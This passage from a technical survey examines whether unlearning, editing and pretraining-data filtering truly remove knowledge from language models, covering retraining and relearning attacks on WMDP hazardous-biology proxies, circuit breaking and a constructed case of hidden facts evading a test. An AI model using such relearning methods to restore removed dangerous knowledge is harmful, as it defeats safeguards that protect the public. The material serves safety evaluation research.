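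Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others, so that the retraining doesn't supply the answers being tested. Suppose a developer removes the locations of five museums and then retrains the model on four of them. If the model now places the fifth in the right city, either it guessed or the answer was still in the weights.

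Their definition of removal makes the goal precise. Take a model that should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true year, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Had the organisation dated from 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should be no different, apart from the random variation of any training run. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

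Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split the facts into two sets, T and V, unlearn both, retrain the model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that those in T give no information about those in V.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), with 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The fourth contained invented birthdays, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, training on random wrong answers (the unlearning counterpart of error injection), and RMU, which disrupts the internal vectors a model computes for unwanted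 material.

Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On the years dataset, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material.

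The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%. The unlearned model would then have regained about 37 of the original model's 45 percentage points above guessing, or 81%.

For the birthdays, by contrast, recovery was below 35% for two of the methods, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger could also test a model that had never learned these facts, and retraining raised its accuracy to 31.2% at most. So if the original model was right nearly every time, a recovery rate of 35% is close to complete removal. Tests that use invented facts learned in fine-tuning, such as the PISTOL contracts, may therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on facts from pretraining. But the evidence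 for this comes from a single dataset, and Li and colleagues' editing methods had more trouble with fine-tuned facts.

The retraining test can also miss facts that a method has hidden. If unlearning hides each fact in a different place, retraining on T may recover the facts in T but not those in V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by teaching a model birthdays in its first half of layers and then training only the second half to hide some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The example is artificial, and ROME's separate rank-one changes might behave differently. A high recovery rate after ROME edits would be good evidence that the old answers had survived, but a low rate would be weak evidence that they had been deleted. The single mask that reversed many unseen ROME edits uses the same logic as Deeb and Roger's test.

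Unlearning has improved somewhat since 2024. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied the same test to WMDP and the years dataset. It compared models that had forgotten equally well before retraining, and found that retraining consistently recovered less accuracy when the paper's technique, MCU, had been added to unlearning.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Editing might withstand retraining better if it changed a different part of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that methods such as causal tracing, which select components by their effect on the output, tend to pick those that read a fact from the subject's vector. Editing those components leaves the fact in the vector, where the model can still use it to answer another prompt. They instead chose the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the vector.

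Guo and colleagues found these layers with a separate analysis for each dataset. The first dataset gives the sport (basketball, baseball or American football) of 1,567 athletes. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma (7 billion parameters) and 2 to 8 in Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). For CounterFact, they identified the components that write the answer into the output, then traced back to the MLP layers that feed those components.

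The researchers edited by fine-tuning only the selected parts, so the study compares where to edit and does not test ROME's algorithm. In one experiment, they made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often, in percent, the models still answered "basketball".

| Parts of the model trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
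| Selected by attribution patching, a faster relative of tracing | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| The whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

Training the lookup layers worked best, but the larger difference was between tracing and every other method that worked on the original prompt. Training the whole model, without trying to locate the facts, removed them far more thoroughly than training the parts that tracing selected.

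The retraining results are similar. Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, retrained the models on the true sports of half of them, and tested the models on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the answers when they had used output tracing to choose where to edit, and about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. But they acknowledge in an appendix that several baselines were competitive with editing the lookup layers, including training the whole model and training randomly selected components. The result is therefore better evidence against using output tracing to choose where to edit than for editing the lookup layers.

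A recovery of 20% doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of the facts are gone. With three sports to choose from, a model that had lost the facts and answered at random would be right about a third of the time. A model that scores lower is probably still biased toward the false answers from the edit, which could be hiding the original ones.

On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the answers, wherever the edits were. Guo and colleagues conclude that this test was too weak to show that the facts had been deleted. They retrained on half of 16 or 64 facts, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628, and CounterFact facts have less in common with each other than facts about which sports athletes play.

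Guo and colleagues also probed the models edited on athletes. After edits to the parts chosen by tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected it least often, and the new sport appeared earlier. These results bear on the fourth sense of deletion, which Li and colleagues did not test. But Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers with the same kind of probe, which gave those edits an advantage, and on Gemma 2 some of the baselines did about as well.

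### Models that never learned the material

Deeb and Roger could test a model that had never learned the invented birthdays, but they had no such control for facts about the twentieth century, because every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about it. Filtering the pretraining data can provide a model that never learned real facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology.

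The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version drops them all, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier reads the flagged documents from the last stage of training and puts the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on general benchmarks.

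O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions from WMDP's biology section. Many of these questions are easy to guess, since choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

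The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topic, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected after their original training. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that unwanted material produces internal vectors unrelated to the original ones.

This training text could itself teach the answers, so it is not a held-out test like Deeb and Roger's. But the filtered models show how long a model takes to learn the material for the first time. A model that learns it much faster must have kept something useful from its earlier training, and by this measure circuit breaking did not remove the knowledge. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles gave even clearer evidence, since those articles could hardly have supplied the answers. It quickly undid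 circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores.

Other studies have compared how well filtering and unlearning hold up under the same later training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU, an unlearning method, with three kinds of filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, overcoming a filter that drops whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and overcoming one that removes individual tokens took 13 times as many. The small gap between RMU and document filtering suggests that document filtering can leave much of the material in the training text. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew.

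*DETER* (2026) used medicine as its test topic and combined filtering with active suppression of the topic during pretraining. At every model size, this made models more than twice as resistant to later medical training as either filtering alone or RMU did. How easily a model can learn a topic therefore depends on more than whether documents about it were missing from its training data.

These studies compare filtering with unlearning, so they give only indirect evidence about editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. O'Brien and colleagues did try something close to replacement, by adding documents with false biology to the last stage of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with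 biological concepts.

### The limits of filtering

Filtered models can still use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put an abstract in the prompt.

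How much this matters depends on why the knowledge is being removed. A model that answers "Paris" after reading that the Louvre is in Paris has not leaked anything, and neither has a model that repeats someone's address after reading it. With dangerous knowledge, the concern is what a person can do with the model's help, and a model that can explain a technical paper may help them even if it never learned the contents in training.

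The resistance to later training is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Their models were also small and less capable than other open models their size, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough proxy for dangerous ability.

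Filtering is easier to apply to a whole topic than to a single fact. To keep a model from learning where the Louvre is, a developer would have to find every document that states or implies its location, including those about the Tuileries Garden. Removing those documents would also keep the model from learning anything else they could have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their strictest filter dropped about one document in twelve to cover one area of biology.

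The overhead of less than 1% applies only when the developer knows what to remove before training starts. If a woman asks a company to delete her address from a model it has already released, the company would have to train a new model without the documents that mention the address, and the copies other people have downloaded would stay the same.
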